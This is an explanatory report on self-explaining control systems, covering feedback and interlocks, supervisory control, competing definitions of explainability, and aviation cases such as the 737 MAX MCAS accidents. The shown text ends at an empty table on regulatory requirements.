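# Self-explaining control systems: controllers that explain themselves to human supervisors from a stored metamodel

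## Controllers and the people who supervise them

A self-explaining control system is an automatic controller that uses a stored description of itself to tell its human supervisors what it is doing and why. Researchers have proposed such systems for factory robots, smart homes, cars and ferries. The proposal makes sense only in the context of ordinary automatic control, where a machine does the minute-by-minute work and a person remains in charge of it.

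Control engineers use "plant" to mean the physical system being controlled, such as a tank, an aircraft or a power grid. The controller is the device or program that measures the plant and acts on it to keep it in the desired state.

### Feedback, and a tank

Most controllers work by feedback. The controller measures something, compares the reading with the desired value, changes something to reduce the difference, and measures again. *Control Loop*, a glossary entry from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), lists the parts of the loop as sensors, the controller, actuators such as valves and motors, and the signals between them. *Empirical Process Control* (Reed, 2021) names three quantities that describe the loop at any moment: the setpoint (the desired value), the process variable (the quantity under control) and the output (the value the controller sends to the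 valve or other device).

In an invented example, a tank supplies liquid to the rest of a plant, and a valve on the inlet pipe lets more in. The controller opens the valve further when the level falls below the setpoint of 2.0 m and closes it when the level rises above that. A valve on the outlet pipe would need the opposite rule, so nobody can interpret a valve movement without knowing which pipe the valve is on.

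The simplest version of the rule makes the correction proportional to the error:

valve opening = gain × (setpoint − level) + bias

Suppose the gain is 100 percentage points of valve travel per metre and the bias is 50 percent. At 2.0 m the valve is half open. At 1.6 m the error is 0.4 m, and the formula gives 90 percent.

Proportional control can mislead anyone watching it because the level can settle below its target when nothing has failed. If users draw more liquid, so that the valve must be 70 percent open just to hold the level steady, the level falls until the error is large enough to open the valve that far. It then stays there, at 1.8 m. Engineers remove this offset by adding a second term that builds up for as long as the error lasts. The common industrial type, the proportional-integral-derivative (PID) controller, has a third term for how fast the error is changing. According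 to Reed, PID controllers can handle most control problems if they are tuned properly.

### Interlocks and modes

Feedback keeps a plant near its setpoint under normal conditions. For abnormal conditions, designers add interlocks, protective rules that override normal control when a measurement crosses a limit. The tank has an interlock that shuts the inlet valve if the pressure inside rises above 6.0 bar, whatever the level. Unlike the level loop, the interlock doesn't steer the tank toward a target. It takes priority over the level loop because a burst tank is much worse than a low one.

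*Towards Self-Explaining Digital Systems* (Drechsler, Lüth and colleagues, 2018) describes a protective stop of this kind on a factory floor, where a two-armed robot builds gearboxes alongside a human worker. Software calculates safety zones around the arms, laser and time-of-flight sensors track the worker's posture, and the arms stop if the worker enters a zone. A monitor displays the zones, but the system cannot explain why an arm has stopped, so the researchers do not count it as fully self-explaining.

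A controller with more than one rule usually has modes. A mode is a condition in which a particular set of rules determines the commands, so the same measurements can lead to different commands in different modes. In automatic mode the level loop moves the tank's valve, and in manual mode the supervisor does. When the interlock has tripped, it holds the valve shut. Similarly, an autopilot corrects a loss of height while holding altitude but permits one while descending.

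A supervisor who is wrong about the mode will be wrong about what the plant does next. This is usually called mode confusion. Drechsler and colleagues define it as a gap between what the user expects and what the system does, which arises because the user has a different internal model of the system. This definition clearly covers a supervisor who does not know that an interlock exists. Read a little more loosely, it also covers one who knows the interlock well but has not noticed that it has tripped.

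### From operator to supervisor

People once did the controller's job. The *Condensed Handbook of Measurement and Control* describes operators who judged a process by sight, feel, smell and sound and corrected it by turning a valve or adding a shovelful of coal. Quality was poor by today's standards and depended heavily on the operator's experience. Then a control unit took over the comparing and correcting, and the operator became its supervisor.

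Engineers call this arrangement supervisory control. In the strict sense, a person gives a computer instructions from time to time and continually receives information from it, while the computer runs the feedback loop by itself. Sometimes the process runs continuously, and the supervisor checks on it and changes the settings when that seems necessary, as with the tank. In other cases the machine carries out an instruction, reports back and waits for the next.

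Larger plants stack these arrangements in layers. Sensors and valves are at the bottom, with small processors above them running the individual loops. Above those, supervisory computers collect information from many loops and drive the operators' screens. Production control and scheduling are higher still. Each layer works over longer intervals than the one below it and hands down goals instead of valve positions. A schedule might call for a certain rate of production, from which the supervisory layer derives a setpoint of 2.0 m for the level loop to maintain. Control engineers call the computers in the middle layer "supervisory", but in this report "supervisor" means the person at the screen.

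Layering keeps the fast feedback close to the plant, so a slow link to the control room cannot make the loop unstable and only limits how quickly the supervisor can issue new instructions. Layering also lets designers automate the situations they understand and leave the rest to a person. These advantages also make the supervisor's job harder, because the loop has usually acted before anyone in the control room sees the result, and the situations that need a human decision tend to be the ones the designers could not solve.

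The first part of the supervisor's job is monitoring, which means watching for readings that depart from what the plant should be doing. The second is setting goals. In *The Vision of Autonomic Computing*, IBM researchers Kephart and Chess (2003) argue that computer systems that manage themselves will greatly reduce human error but greatly magnify the consequences of any error people make in specifying goals. Such mistakes are also hard to trace, because a goal affects behaviour only indirectly. Even a simple goal can have exceptions. Kephart (2005), in *Research Challenges of Autonomic Computing*, gives the example of a rule to update an operating system every four months. The rule looks easy to program, but the update might break other software, or the machine might be too busy to take down.

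The supervisor also intervenes by changing a setpoint, switching to manual or shutting the plant down, often with little time to decide. In *The dawning of the autonomic computing era*, Ganek and Corbi (2003) attribute about 40 percent of computer system outages to operator error. They blame systems that are too difficult to understand and decisions that people must make in seconds, and explicitly not poor training. This diagnosis supported their case for IBM's own programme, but it fits control rooms well enough. Finally, the supervisor is accountable for the results, including those the controller produced without the supervisor's approval.

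### The tank at 14:02

At 14:02 the tank's level reads 1.6 m, so the supervisor expects the valve to open to about 90 percent, by the formula above. Instead, the valve closes. The pressure reads 6.3 bar.

| | Level loop | Pressure interlock |
|---|---|---|
| Measures | Level | Pressure |
| Compares with | Setpoint of 2.0 m | Limit of 6.0 bar |
| Reading at 14:02 | 1.6 m | 6.3 bar |
| Command to the valve | Open | Shut |

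Both rules have worked as their designers intended, and the interlock takes priority. On the supervisor's level display, however, this would look the same as a valve that has failed shut, a colleague's switch to manual, or a setpoint that somebody lowered without mentioning it. Each of these needs a different response, and a wrong guess could be dangerous. A supervisor who blames the valve might try to force it open and so push more liquid into a tank that is already over its pressure limit.

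A single tank hardly justifies special software, since a lamp marked "high pressure" would tell the supervisor enough. Supervision is harder when there are many controllers or settings. Müller-Schloer, von der Malsburg and Würtz (2004), in *Organic Computing*, mention the hundred or so controllers in a single car. Ganek and Corbi describe business computing systems with hundreds of components and thousands of tuning parameters. Nobody can fit a lamp for every combination of rules, and a screen with thousands of lamps would not help much.

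The proposed controller stores a description of itself, called the metamodel, and uses it to answer when the supervisor asks "why?". Many controllers already contain a plant model, which describes how the tank behaves, such as how fast the level rises at a given valve opening, and they use it to choose their actions. The metamodel describes the control system's parts, goals, modes and rules, and the reasons for them. When the supervisor asks why the valve closed at 14:02, a program compares the metamodel with the record of what happened and replies that the interlock shut the valve because the pressure had passed 6.0 bar. Drechsler and colleagues point out that designers often write much of this description anyway, when they specify requirements and model the system to check the design, but discard the model once the system is in service. The researchers suggest keeping a simplified version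 in operation, since the full model with its proofs would be too large.

### Where the idea got its name

The proposal grew out of work on computer systems that run themselves. In March 2001 Paul Horn, IBM's director of research, told the US National Academy of Engineering that complexity was the obstacle to the next era of computing. In October IBM published a manifesto proposing "autonomic computing", named after the autonomic nervous system, which regulates heart rate and body temperature without conscious attention. In the design that Kephart and Chess describe, a software manager monitors a resource such as a database or a server, analyses what it finds, plans a change and executes it, using a shared store of knowledge at every step. This is feedback control in which the plant is a computer system and people supply the goals.

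IBM's scheme for autonomic systems did not include self-explanation. Its four main properties were self-configuration, self-healing, self-optimisation and self-protection. Ganek and Corbi reproduce Horn's eight characteristics of an autonomic system, the first being that it must "know itself" and the last that it should meet the user's needs while keeping its complexity hidden. A system could hide routine detail and still explain itself on request, but IBM's list requires only that it hide the detail. By 2005 Kephart was writing that people would need new languages and metaphors to monitor, visualise and control autonomic systems, partly acknowledging the omission.

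The term "self-explaining" came from a parallel German effort, organic computing, which set out to give technical systems lifelike qualities such as robustness and adaptability. It began with a workshop in November 2002. The position paper that followed, VDE/ITG/GI's *Organic Computing*, from the German societies for computing and information technology, named the same four properties as IBM. In August 2004 Müller-Schloer and colleagues added a fifth, *selbst-erklärend*, or self-explaining. They argued that a developer who is responsible for a self-organising system must keep some insight into it and some means of control. Their example of what could go wrong without control was a learning traffic-light controller that tries turning all four lights green. They also remarked in passing that an artificial neural network is not self-explaining.

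The term "self-explaining" stayed in use, and Bellman, Hinchey and colleagues (2008) include it in their definition of an organic system in *08141 Abstracts Collection*, the record of a seminar on organic computing. The 2004 article had the developer in mind, whereas Tomforde, Sick and Müller-Schloer (2017), in *Organic Computing in the Spotlight*, write about the user, who must always keep ultimate control despite having no part in low-level decisions. The system must therefore be able to give reasons for its decisions on request, and must ask for help. Tomforde and colleagues want partial autonomy, which puts the user in roughly the same position as the supervisor in front of the tank.

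Progress in building such systems has lagged behind the concept. Beyer, Wisy and Tomforde (2026), in *Self-Explainability in Self-Adaptive and Self-Organising Systems*, searched four research libraries for work published after 2000, kept 105 of 507 studies, and judged that 24 of them dealt with self-explanation as they define it. They applied that definition loosely, since only a few of the 24 clearly met it. Many were mainly conceptual, with a proof of concept at most.

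## What counts as a system explaining itself

At 14:02 the tank's controller could offer the supervisor a pressure reading, an alarm code, a log of the last minute's commands, or the statement that the interlock shut the valve. A plant owner who orders an "explainable" controller needs to know which of these the supplier must deliver. Researchers have written several definitions that address this question. All of them require an explanation to produce understanding in somebody, but they differ on who or what may do the explaining.

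### A definition with a listener in it

Much of the later work builds on *Explainability as a Non-Functional Requirement* (Köhl, Baum and colleagues, 2019). A non-functional requirement is a quality that a system must have, such as safety or speed, rather than a task it must perform. The paper defines an explanation as information that makes any representative member of a target group understand a particular aspect of some phenomenon in a particular context. A system is explainable if some means can produce such an explanation for that group in that context.

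In the tank example, the phenomenon is the valve closing, and the aspect is why it closed rather than how fast. The target group is control-room operators. The context is a low level, high pressure and perhaps a minute to decide. The means is the program that consults the metamodel.

Because the definition includes a target group, a system is explainable only relative to that group. Bohlender and Köhl (2019), in *Towards a Characterization of Explainable Systems*, give the example of a car navigation system that sends the driver off the freeway and back on at the next junction because of a radio message about an accident. The raw message log contains this reason and would explain the detour to an engineer, but an average driver could not understand it and would do better with a symbol on the map. The log and the symbol carry the same information in different representations. The definition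 disregards drivers who cannot read the map either, because a "representative" member has the knowledge and abilities typical of the group.

The aspect clause rules out blanket claims, since a controller may be able to explain why it shut the valve but not why its gain is 100. The context clause excludes an answer that would suit a training room but takes too long to read in an emergency. The means clause excludes a system whose behaviour could be explained in theory but for which no available means can produce the explanation. Bohlender and Köhl otherwise interpret the means broadly, accepting another program, a human expert or a printed manual. They also point out that the means only has to be able to produce the explanation, so a program that could explain the closed valve but doesn't do so when the supervisor asks would still satisfy the definition. They left that gap for later work.

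What counts as an explanation depends mostly on the word "understand". Bohlender and Köhl require actual understanding, not the feeling of it, and admit that the difference is hard to define. They suggest looking at effects, such as whether an engineer can find and fix a bug after reading the explanation, but warn that giving the engineer the fix would have the same effect. Similarly, the instruction "do not force the valve open" might prevent an accident at the tank without explaining anything.

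Bersani, Camilli and colleagues (2023) propose a simpler measurement in *A Conceptual Framework for Explainability Requirements in Software-Intensive Systems*. In their example, robots and staff in a hospital compete for equipment. A nurse rates a sample of explanations from 1 to 5, and the system passes if the average is above a threshold such as 4. This is easy to test, but it measures how good the explanations seem to the nurse, which Bohlender and Köhl did not want to rely on.

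### When explainer and explained are the same

An explainable system need not do its own explaining. Bohlender and Köhl treat self-explanation as a special case. A system S that is explainable by some means M is self-explainable when M = S.

*In Terms of Explainability* (Leue, Bairy and Schwammberger, 2026) revises the definition after comparing earlier versions clause by clause. It distinguishes the explaining system, S_E, from the system whose behaviour needs explaining, S_X, and defines a system as self-explainable when it is explainable and S_E = S_X. The paper presents this distinction as a change from all existing definitions, although Bohlender and Köhl had already allowed the explainer to be a different system.

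Leue and colleagues make a more useful addition by giving each system its own context. In their example, Bob tries several times to order a coffee at a smart coffee machine and gives up. Later an app on his phone notifies him that the order failed because the machine was still being cleaned. The failed order and the message happened at different times and on different devices. Leue and colleagues compare the two times to define whether an explanation comes before, during or after the event. A warning that the tank's pressure is rising and that the inlet valve will shut at 6.0 bar would come before the event.

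They also changed what an explanation has to achieve. It need only contribute to understanding, because explaining usually takes several exchanges, but it must serve a goal, such as trust in the system. Later in the paper they tightened the definition to require that the information be "provably correct" and contribute "measurably". By correct they mean that somebody could deduce the explanation from proven models of the system and its surroundings.

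They support the tighter version by analysing two invented traffic scenarios, with no human participants. They concede that something can be an explanation without these qualities, and that models of a system's surroundings are always idealised. Taken literally, the requirement would therefore disqualify nearly every explanation given in a real plant. Even the answer that the pressure passed 6.0 bar depends on a sensor that nobody has proved correct. "Provably correct" works better as an aim for designers than as a test of whether something is an explanation.

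### What a log or a status screen lacks

A trace is the time-stamped record of measurements, internal states and commands. An engineer could use it to work out that the pressure crossed the limit and that the valve command then dropped to zero. The 2026 review by Beyer and colleagues, which found so few working systems, didn't count any approach based on logging as self-explaining, because the reader of a log has to work out the explanation. Beyer and colleagues thought most of these approaches would need little extra work to qualify. A status display also leaves the explanation to the reader, and it covers only the present. "Valve shut, pressure 6.3 bar" gives the supervisor both facts but not the connection between them.

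Transparency and interpretability concern how open a system is to inspection, and researchers often use these words interchangeably with explainability. Leue and colleagues define interpretability as the ability to provide meaning in understandable terms, and explainability as the ability to provide information that helps a human understand, but these definitions differ little. Beyer and colleagues distinguish the two more clearly. They treat interpretability as passive, meaning that the system discloses its internal processes and users must make sense of them on their own. Anyone who knows algebra can interpret the level loop's formula, and the plant owner could make the interlock transparent by posting its rule on the control-room wall, but the supervisor would still not know which of the two rules acted at 14:02.

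Self-diagnosis is a search for faults. The tank has none at 14:02, so a perfect diagnostic routine would correctly report that the valve, sensors and controller are all working properly, which would leave the supervisor just as puzzled.

Engineers call a system self-aware if it has knowledge about itself and its environment and uses that knowledge to reason about its own behaviour. Beyer and colleagues say the main difference between self-awareness and self-explanation is the audience, since a self-aware system mainly addresses itself. A metamodel is this kind of knowledge, and a controller could use an excellent one only to reconfigure its own control loops, without telling anyone anything.

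### Hard cases at the tank

Suppose the panel shows only the alarm code A-112, which the manual lists as a high-pressure trip. Under the 2019 definition, whether the code counts as an explanation depends on the audience. Operators who know the code and what the interlock does may learn all they need from it. Beyer and colleagues instead require an explanation of behaviour to connect the circumstances that led to it, at least one reason for it, and the steps of the behaviour itself. "The valve closed because the pressure passed 6.0 bar and the interlock overrides the level loop" is therefore complete, but "because the pressure was high" is not. The bare code also fails, even when the operator is experienced. Under the looser wording of Leue and colleagues, the code would pass for almost anyone with a manual, since it contributes something.

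Researchers disagree more sharply about whether a chart of which inputs mattered counts as an explanation. Two popular techniques, LIME and SHAP, score how much each input contributed to a program's output, and for the closed valve they would presumably give most of the weight to pressure. Beyer and colleagues excluded every method that rests on these scores alone. They take the same view of heatmaps over medical images, which leave the clinician to work out how the highlighted pixels relate to the diagnosis. Bersani and colleagues, by contrast, say that the explanation of a single event should be the sum of the effects of the observable factors. In their hospital, such an explanation might tell a doctor that inattentiveness is the main cause of a patient's high stress.

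Both positions fit the 2019 definition, which leaves the matter to the listener. For the tank, the chart would be a poor substitute for the rule. It would direct the supervisor to the pressure but would not show that the pressure has a fixed limit, or that crossing the limit overrides the level loop. The supervisor needs both facts to predict what the valve will do next.

Suppose a programmer has made the screen display "Valve closed: high pressure" whenever the valve shuts while the level is low. At 14:02 the message is true and gives the supervisor a correct belief. But the screen would have displayed the same message if the valve had stuck shut at normal pressure. Bohlender and Köhl have the best answer to this case. A street map carries information about the streets because a different layout would have produced a different map. The programmer's message does not depend on the cause of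 the closure in that way, so it carries no information about the cause, and on their account it is a made-up story that happens to be true.

The clauses about listeners would not catch an explanation that doesn't match what produced the system's output, and neither would checking that the sentence has all its parts. In their review, Beyer and colleagues include a system by Rashid and colleagues among those that meet their definition. It asks a language model to label a web address as harmless or phishing and to justify the label within forty words. Beyer and colleagues mention no check that the justification matches what produced the label. Catching such a mismatch in a working system is harder than defining it.

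A correct answer can also fail to be an explanation because its audience cannot understand it. If the screen shows the night shift a correct logical formula over the interlock's variables, and operators typically cannot read such formulas, the formula is not an explanation for them under the 2019 definition. A message that most operators would understand still counts, even if tonight's operator is in the first week of the job and does not understand it, because the definition refers to representative members of a group.

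Chazette, Brunotte and Speith (2021), in *Exploring Explainability*, would disagree. Drawing on a review of 229 papers and a workshop with philosophers and psychologists, they define a system as explainable to an addressee if some entity enables that addressee to understand it. The message does not enable the new operator to understand the system. A group of addressees is easier to specify in a contract, but the supervisor on duty is one person, and explaining the system well to that person requires some idea of what he or she already knows.

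### How far existing systems get

For their review, Beyer and colleagues searched work on systems and explanation, leaving out education, for words beginning with "self-expla", "self-interpreta", "self-diagno" or "self-reflect". The search ran up to April 2025. Two of the researchers independently judged each paper's title, abstract and keywords, and a third settled disagreements. They then read 154 papers in full and kept 105. Only 56 of those defined explainability, even implicitly. The researchers did not search for "self-aware", so they may have missed systems that they themselves would consider close to self-explaining.

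They define self-explainability as "the ability to generate and output explanations of behaviour at runtime". Behaviour here means particular actions in particular situations. A general account of what a system can and cannot do is an explanation of the model, which may supply useful background. "At runtime" covers answers given during the action, answers given shortly afterwards, and the slow reconstruction of a complicated failure. Only 24 of the 105 studies met this definition.

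The researchers also proposed a scale from 0 to 5, modelled on the levels of vehicle autonomy, in which each level includes the abilities of those below it. The last column gives examples for the tank.

| Level | Name | Requirement | At the tank |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No explainability | No explanation in the defined sense | A display of level, pressure and valve position |
| 1 | Explainability ("SX-ready") | An explanation exists and people can obtain it at run time | The supervisor asks why the valve closed, and the program answers |
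| 2 | Self-explainability | The system detects behaviour that needs explaining and explains it unprompted | The answer appears as the valve closes |
| 3 | Target-specific | Different groups get different explanations | An engineer also gets the rule and the readings |
| 4 | Adaptable | The system adjusts explanations to specific needs or elaborates on request | The supervisor asks why the limit is 6.0 bar and gets the designers' reason |
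| 5 | Full | The system can explain all past, present, future and hypothetical behaviour to every relevant group | The program predicts what would happen if the supervisor forced the valve open |

No implemented system is above Level 2. Five reach that level: a smart home, a model car that classifies its own anomalies, a driving simulator, an aircraft assembly line and a detector of camouflaged objects. Eight more are at Level 1. The remaining eleven are concepts or theories, and their ratings describe what the designers hope to achieve.

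The individual ratings call for some caution. Beyer and colleagues place the camouflage detector at Level 2 for an output that includes a heat map and percentages, although they reject heat maps as explanations elsewhere in the review. They also contradict themselves about which concept reaches Level 4 on paper. In the text, it is only a framework by Blumreiter, Greenyer and colleagues (2019), but the table of ratings puts that framework at Level 3 and gives the 4 to the 2018 proposal by Drechsler, Lüth and colleagues. Neither inconsistency affects the main result that working systems cluster at the bottom of the scale.

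### Answers on request and explainers on the outside

The review's definition of self-explainability does not specify who must start the conversation. On the scale, however, a system that only answers questions stays at Level 1, and the name "self-explainability" begins at Level 2. Nine of the 24 studies that meet the definition, eight implemented systems and one concept, therefore fall below Level 2. Blumreiter and colleagues' goal, by contrast, is systems that can answer questions at run time about their past, current and future behaviour. Leue (2025), in *Validation of the MAB-EX Framework through Requirements Analysis and a Case Study*, explains that either the listener or the system can trigger an explanation in their framework, which is named for its steps Monitor, Analyse, Build and Explain.

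In *On the Origins of Self-Explainability in Cyber-Physical Systems*, Akbari and Drechsler want explanations to rest on models and logs that belong to the system. They write that an explanation should not be treated as "an on-demand output", but their concern seems to be where the explanation comes from, not whether it answers a question. They discuss without objection a method called CIRCE, which starts when a user poses a query.

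An unprompted explanation is very useful to a supervisor who has no reason to ask for one, such as somebody who is looking at another screen at 14:02 or who wrongly believes that the level loop is still in control. However, Beyer and colleagues warn that a system which explains continuously may cause users to overlook what is important. Taking the initiative is valuable, but it is odd to make it part of the definition, because a colleague who answers well but only when asked is still explaining.

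Whether an outside explainer counts is harder to settle. Suppose the tank's controller is an old device, and a new program on a separate computer reads its data, consults a metamodel and answers the supervisor. *Behavior-Driven Explainability* (2026) reserves "self-explanation" for an explanation that comes from the system itself, not a third party. *Explain It for Safety*, by Schwammberger, Rakow and colleagues, requires the system to derive the explanation without outside help. Bersani and colleagues require the means of explanation to be part of the system. Beyer and colleagues accept the separate program because it becomes a module of an extended system, and they note that several approaches they reviewed already work this way.

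The stricter definitions fit poorly with the designs their supporters favour. Schwammberger and Leue both work with the MAB-EX framework, which Leue describes as an additional system or subsystem that analyses the system whose behaviour needs explaining. This counts as self-explanation only if both are treated as parts of one system. Bohlender and Köhl define a system as a delineated set of entities that may interact to realise some function, so whether S_E equals S_X depends on where one draws the system's boundary.

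The explaining program's access to data matters more to the supervisor than where engineers draw the system's boundary. Bohlender and Köhl suppose that a faithful explainer needs deep access to the system's internals. A program on a separate computer has that access if it can read the interlock's state as well as its rule. If it can read only the level, the pressure and the valve position, it can only infer the cause, and it would attribute the valve's position to the interlock even if the valve had happened to jam just as the pressure passed 6.0 bar.

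## Why controllers are expected to justify themselves, and what rules require

The definitions do not require a plant owner to buy a controller that explains itself. The usual argument for requiring one starts from the supervisor's position and has four steps.

1. The supervisor answers for the outcome, even when the controller acted alone.
2. People cannot answer for what they do not understand.
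3. People cannot come to understand complex automation just by watching it.
4. Therefore the automation must give them its reasons.

Whether people must understand an event to answer for it depends on what "answer for" means. Paying compensation requires no understanding, and a water company may have to pay for the damage when a tank bursts even if nobody was at fault. But philosophers since Aristotle have held that people deserve blame only if they knew, or should have known, what they were doing. Giving an account also requires understanding, since a supervisor who never knew why a valve closed cannot explain it to an inquiry.

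If a supervisor is responsible for a controller they don't understand, either the controller can explain itself or the supervisor can be relieved of responsibility. Elish's *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) describes how blame for the failure of an automated system can fall on the nearest human operator, who had little control over it. Somebody persuaded by its examples might conclude that the manufacturer should take the blame, without requiring the controller to explain itself. The demand for reasons has force only as long as the supervisor stays responsible. International aviation rules settle this by making the pilot in command responsible for the flight whether or not he or she is handling the controls.

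Even if supervisors need understanding, they might get it from training, a clearer display or a simpler controller. The argument also needs the claim that none of these would do as well as a controller that gives reasons.

Designers of self-explaining systems often give reasons other than responsibility. Drechsler and colleagues argue that people will use a safety-critical system only if they are convinced that its designers got it right, and that a mathematical proof of correctness takes too much study to convince most of them. They therefore want the system to explain why it works, to what extent it works and when it may not. This is a weaker basis for a legal duty, since people could be persuaded to accept a system that doesn't deserve it. In the argument from responsibility, the goal is at least that the supervisor understands the system.

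### Automation surprises

Most of the evidence that watching a controller is not enough comes from aviation, where the controllers are complex, the supervisors are highly trained and investigators record what went wrong. In the 1980s airlines began flying aircraft with "glass cockpits", in which screens replaced most of the dials and a computer could fly much of the route. Earl Wiener, a human factors researcher, surveyed pilots of one such aircraft, the Boeing 757, for a NASA report, *Human Factors of Advanced Technology ("Glass Cockpit") Transport Aircraft* (1989). He found that pilots kept asking what the automation was doing, why it was doing that, and what it would do next. About 55 percent agreed that it still surprised them after more than a year on the aircraft.

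This figure comes from pilots' own reports, and a "surprise" could be anything from a puzzling display to an emergency. Nadine Sarter and David Woods got a similar answer from pilots of a different Boeing, then observed twenty airline pilots in a simulator. The pilots managed routine tasks well, but in unusual situations under time pressure, many lost track of the active mode or did not fully understand how the modes fitted together.

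In *How in the World Did We Ever Get into That Mode?* (1995), Sarter and Woods explain why newer automation is harder to follow. On older devices the mode changed only when the user changed it, so the typical mistake was an action that would have been right in another mode. A mistake of this kind probably caused the 1992 crash of an Air Inter Airbus near Strasbourg, which killed 87 people. Investigators thought it most likely that the crew had entered 3.3 for a descent angle of 3.3 degrees while the autopilot was in a mode that treated the same digits as 3,300 feet per minute. The aircraft descended about four times as fast as the crew intended.

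Automation that is more independent also changes mode without an instruction, for example when the aircraft reaches a target altitude or comes close to a limit. Supervisors then typically make the mistake of doing nothing, because they see no reason to act. The tank's interlock changed mode in this way at 14:02, when a different rule took over the valve although nobody had touched the panel.

The loss of Asiana Airlines flight 214 at San Francisco in 2013 shows how little a status display may help. During the approach, the pilot's actions put the automatic throttle into a mode called HOLD, in which it no longer controlled airspeed. The display showed the word HOLD, but the crew still expected the throttle to keep the aircraft from slowing down. The aircraft hit the seawall short of the runway, and three people died. The crew could see the current mode, but they also needed to know what the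 automation would do next. To know that the throttle would not maintain airspeed, they had to remember how HOLD worked, which the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) thought Boeing's manuals and the airline's training described inadequately.

Later generations of airliners have had lower accident rates, and these findings do not mean that glass cockpits are more dangerous than the ones they replaced. The research shows that trained people often could not tell from the displays they had which rule was in force or what followed from it. It leaves open whether they could have done so with a better display.

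### The automatic trim on the 737 MAX

Two Boeing 737 MAX crashes are the obvious test of the argument. Lion Air flight 610 crashed into the sea off Indonesia on 29 October 2018, killing 189 people, and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed on 10 March 2019, killing 157. Both involved a control function, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which adjusted the horizontal stabiliser. Pilots use this movable tail surface to trim the aircraft, or balance it so that it holds its attitude without constant pressure on the control column.

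MCAS compensated for larger engines that tended to push the nose up when it was already high. When a pilot was flying by hand with the flaps up, and the angle of attack (the angle between the wing and the oncoming air) exceeded a threshold, MCAS moved the stabiliser to lower the nose, at 0.27 degrees per second for up to about nine seconds. The aircraft had two angle-of-attack sensors, but MCAS used only one on any flight. If the pilot trimmed the other way, MCAS stopped, then started again five seconds later if the reading was still high.

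The Lion Air crew could not have known this. Boeing had left MCAS out of the crew's manual, with the agreement of the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). No light or message showed when it activated. The trim wheels beside the pilots' knees turned, but they also turn in normal flight when an older function, the speed trim system, adjusts the stabiliser. On earlier 737s, pulling back on the column stopped automatic trim that was pushing the nose down. Boeing had disabled this for MCAS, so a pilot who used the familiar check would have drawn the wrong conclusion.

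The flight before the accident shows the effect of the missing information. Mechanics had just fitted a replacement angle-of-attack sensor that read about 21 degrees too high, and MCAS repeatedly lowered the nose on the way to Jakarta. The crew, with an off-duty pilot in the cockpit, switched off the electric trim and landed safely. The captain wrote in the maintenance log that the speed trim system was running in the wrong direction, a reasonable guess for someone who had never heard of MCAS. The log did not mention the sensor, and the mechanics worked on other parts and released the aircraft for flight 610 the next morning.

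Suppose the cockpit had displayed one line: "Automatic trim is lowering the nose because the left angle-of-attack sensor reads too high." In the log, that line would probably have sent the mechanics to the faulty part, and this may be the strongest argument for it. It would also have alerted the crew of flight 610 to a system they did not know about and directed them to one sensor. The captain trimmed against MCAS more than twenty times before he handed control to the first officer, so he had several minutes when the line could have helped.

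The wording of the explanation would have mattered. "Because the nose is too high" also describes the rule MCAS followed, but it states a false reading as fact, and a crew who believed it might have helped push the nose down. A system that reads only one sensor cannot determine whether that sensor is wrong, but it can report which sensor it used and the value, so the pilots can compare them with the instruments on the other side.

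Even a well-worded line would have had to compete with other alarms for the pilots' attention. The false angle-of-attack reading also set off the stick shaker, which vibrates the column to warn of a stall, and produced alerts about airspeed and altitude. In 2019 the NTSB reviewed Boeing's safety assessment and found that the company had tested pilots' reactions to unintended MCAS activation without these other alarms. It recommended that the FAA develop standards for diagnostic tools that help crews see which failure matters most, which is fairly close to asking for an explanation.

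On flight 302 the line would have made much less difference, because the crew already had the reason but no workable way to act on it. After the Lion Air crash, Boeing had issued a bulletin describing the symptoms and the remedy. The left sensor read 74.5 degrees while the right one read 15.3. The crew recognised the problem and switched off the electric trim within minutes of take-off, as the bulletin instructed. But the aircraft was flying so fast that the force of the air on the tail made the trim wheel too hard to turn by hand. They apparently switched the electric trim back on, MCAS acted again, and they could not recover.

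The repair that the FAA approved in November 2020 mostly changed the controller. The new software compares the two sensors and disables MCAS if they differ by more than 5.5 degrees. MCAS now acts once per event instead of repeatedly, and never with more force than the pilots can counter with the column. The FAA also required new procedures, new training and a working alert for disagreement between the sensors. The accidents support the claim that supervisors cannot work out a hidden rule by watching its effects. They give much less support to the claim that giving pilots the controller's reasons would have been enough, and none to the idea that an explanation can replace a second sensor.

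### Tested reliability, familiar devices and manuals

Some critics argue that supervisors do not need reasons from a controller that has proved reliable. London (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions*, makes this argument about medicine, where doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked, because they had evidence that it did. By analogy, a plant owner should ask for test results and treat the controller's reasons as optional.

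Testing can rarely establish the reliability that dangerous plants need. If failures occur at a constant rate of λ per hour, the chance of seeing none in t hours of testing is e^(−λt). To be 95 percent confident that the rate is below λ, testers must bring this chance down to 0.05, which takes about 3/λ hours without a failure. For airliners, regulators commonly aim for less than one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours. Showing this by testing alone would take about three billion hours, or more than 340,000 years. Butler and Finelli made the same point about flight software in 1993.

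Designers therefore rely on analysis as well, and the analysis includes assumptions about people. Boeing's assessment of MCAS assumed that pilots would recognise an unwanted activation and counter it within seconds. The system looked safe enough partly because pilots were there to correct it, but nobody had told them it existed. When a safety case depends on the supervisor, the controller's reliability cannot replace the supervisor's understanding. The argument for relying on reliability is stronger when nobody could react in time. The tank's interlock has to shut the valve before a person could decide to, so it should be trusted on the basis of testing. Its explanation is useful afterwards, when the supervisor is deciding what to do about the pressure.

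The argument for explanation applies to people whose job is to notice trouble and intervene. Most drivers can't explain how anti-lock brakes work, and most passengers can't explain what stops a lift from falling, but they use both safely because the driver only has to keep pressing the pedal and nobody expects the passenger to take over from the lift. Even a supervisor doesn't need to understand every part of the system. The tank's supervisor needs to know which rule closed the valve, what set it off and what will release it, but not how a pressure sensor turns force into a voltage.

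The most serious objection is that a manual or a training course could supply this much at a lower cost. Two pages on MCAS in the crew's manual would have filled the worst gaps in the Lion Air crew's knowledge, with no new software to certify. Training also reaches supervisors before an emergency, when they have time to think, whereas an on-screen reason arrives during the emergency and takes attention away from something else.

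A manual can describe only what the controller does in general, so the supervisor still has to work out why a valve closed this time. The pilots in Wiener's study were trained and had flown the aircraft for more than a year, but the automation still surprised them. Training should come first, but an explanation of the particular event is worth adding when several rules could have produced the same behaviour and the supervisor must choose between different responses. Experiments are needed to show whether supervisors then choose better.

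### What the rules demand

None of the following rules gives a supervisor an enforceable right, as of December 2026, to ask a controller "why?" and get an answer.

| Rule | What it demands | Who benefits | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
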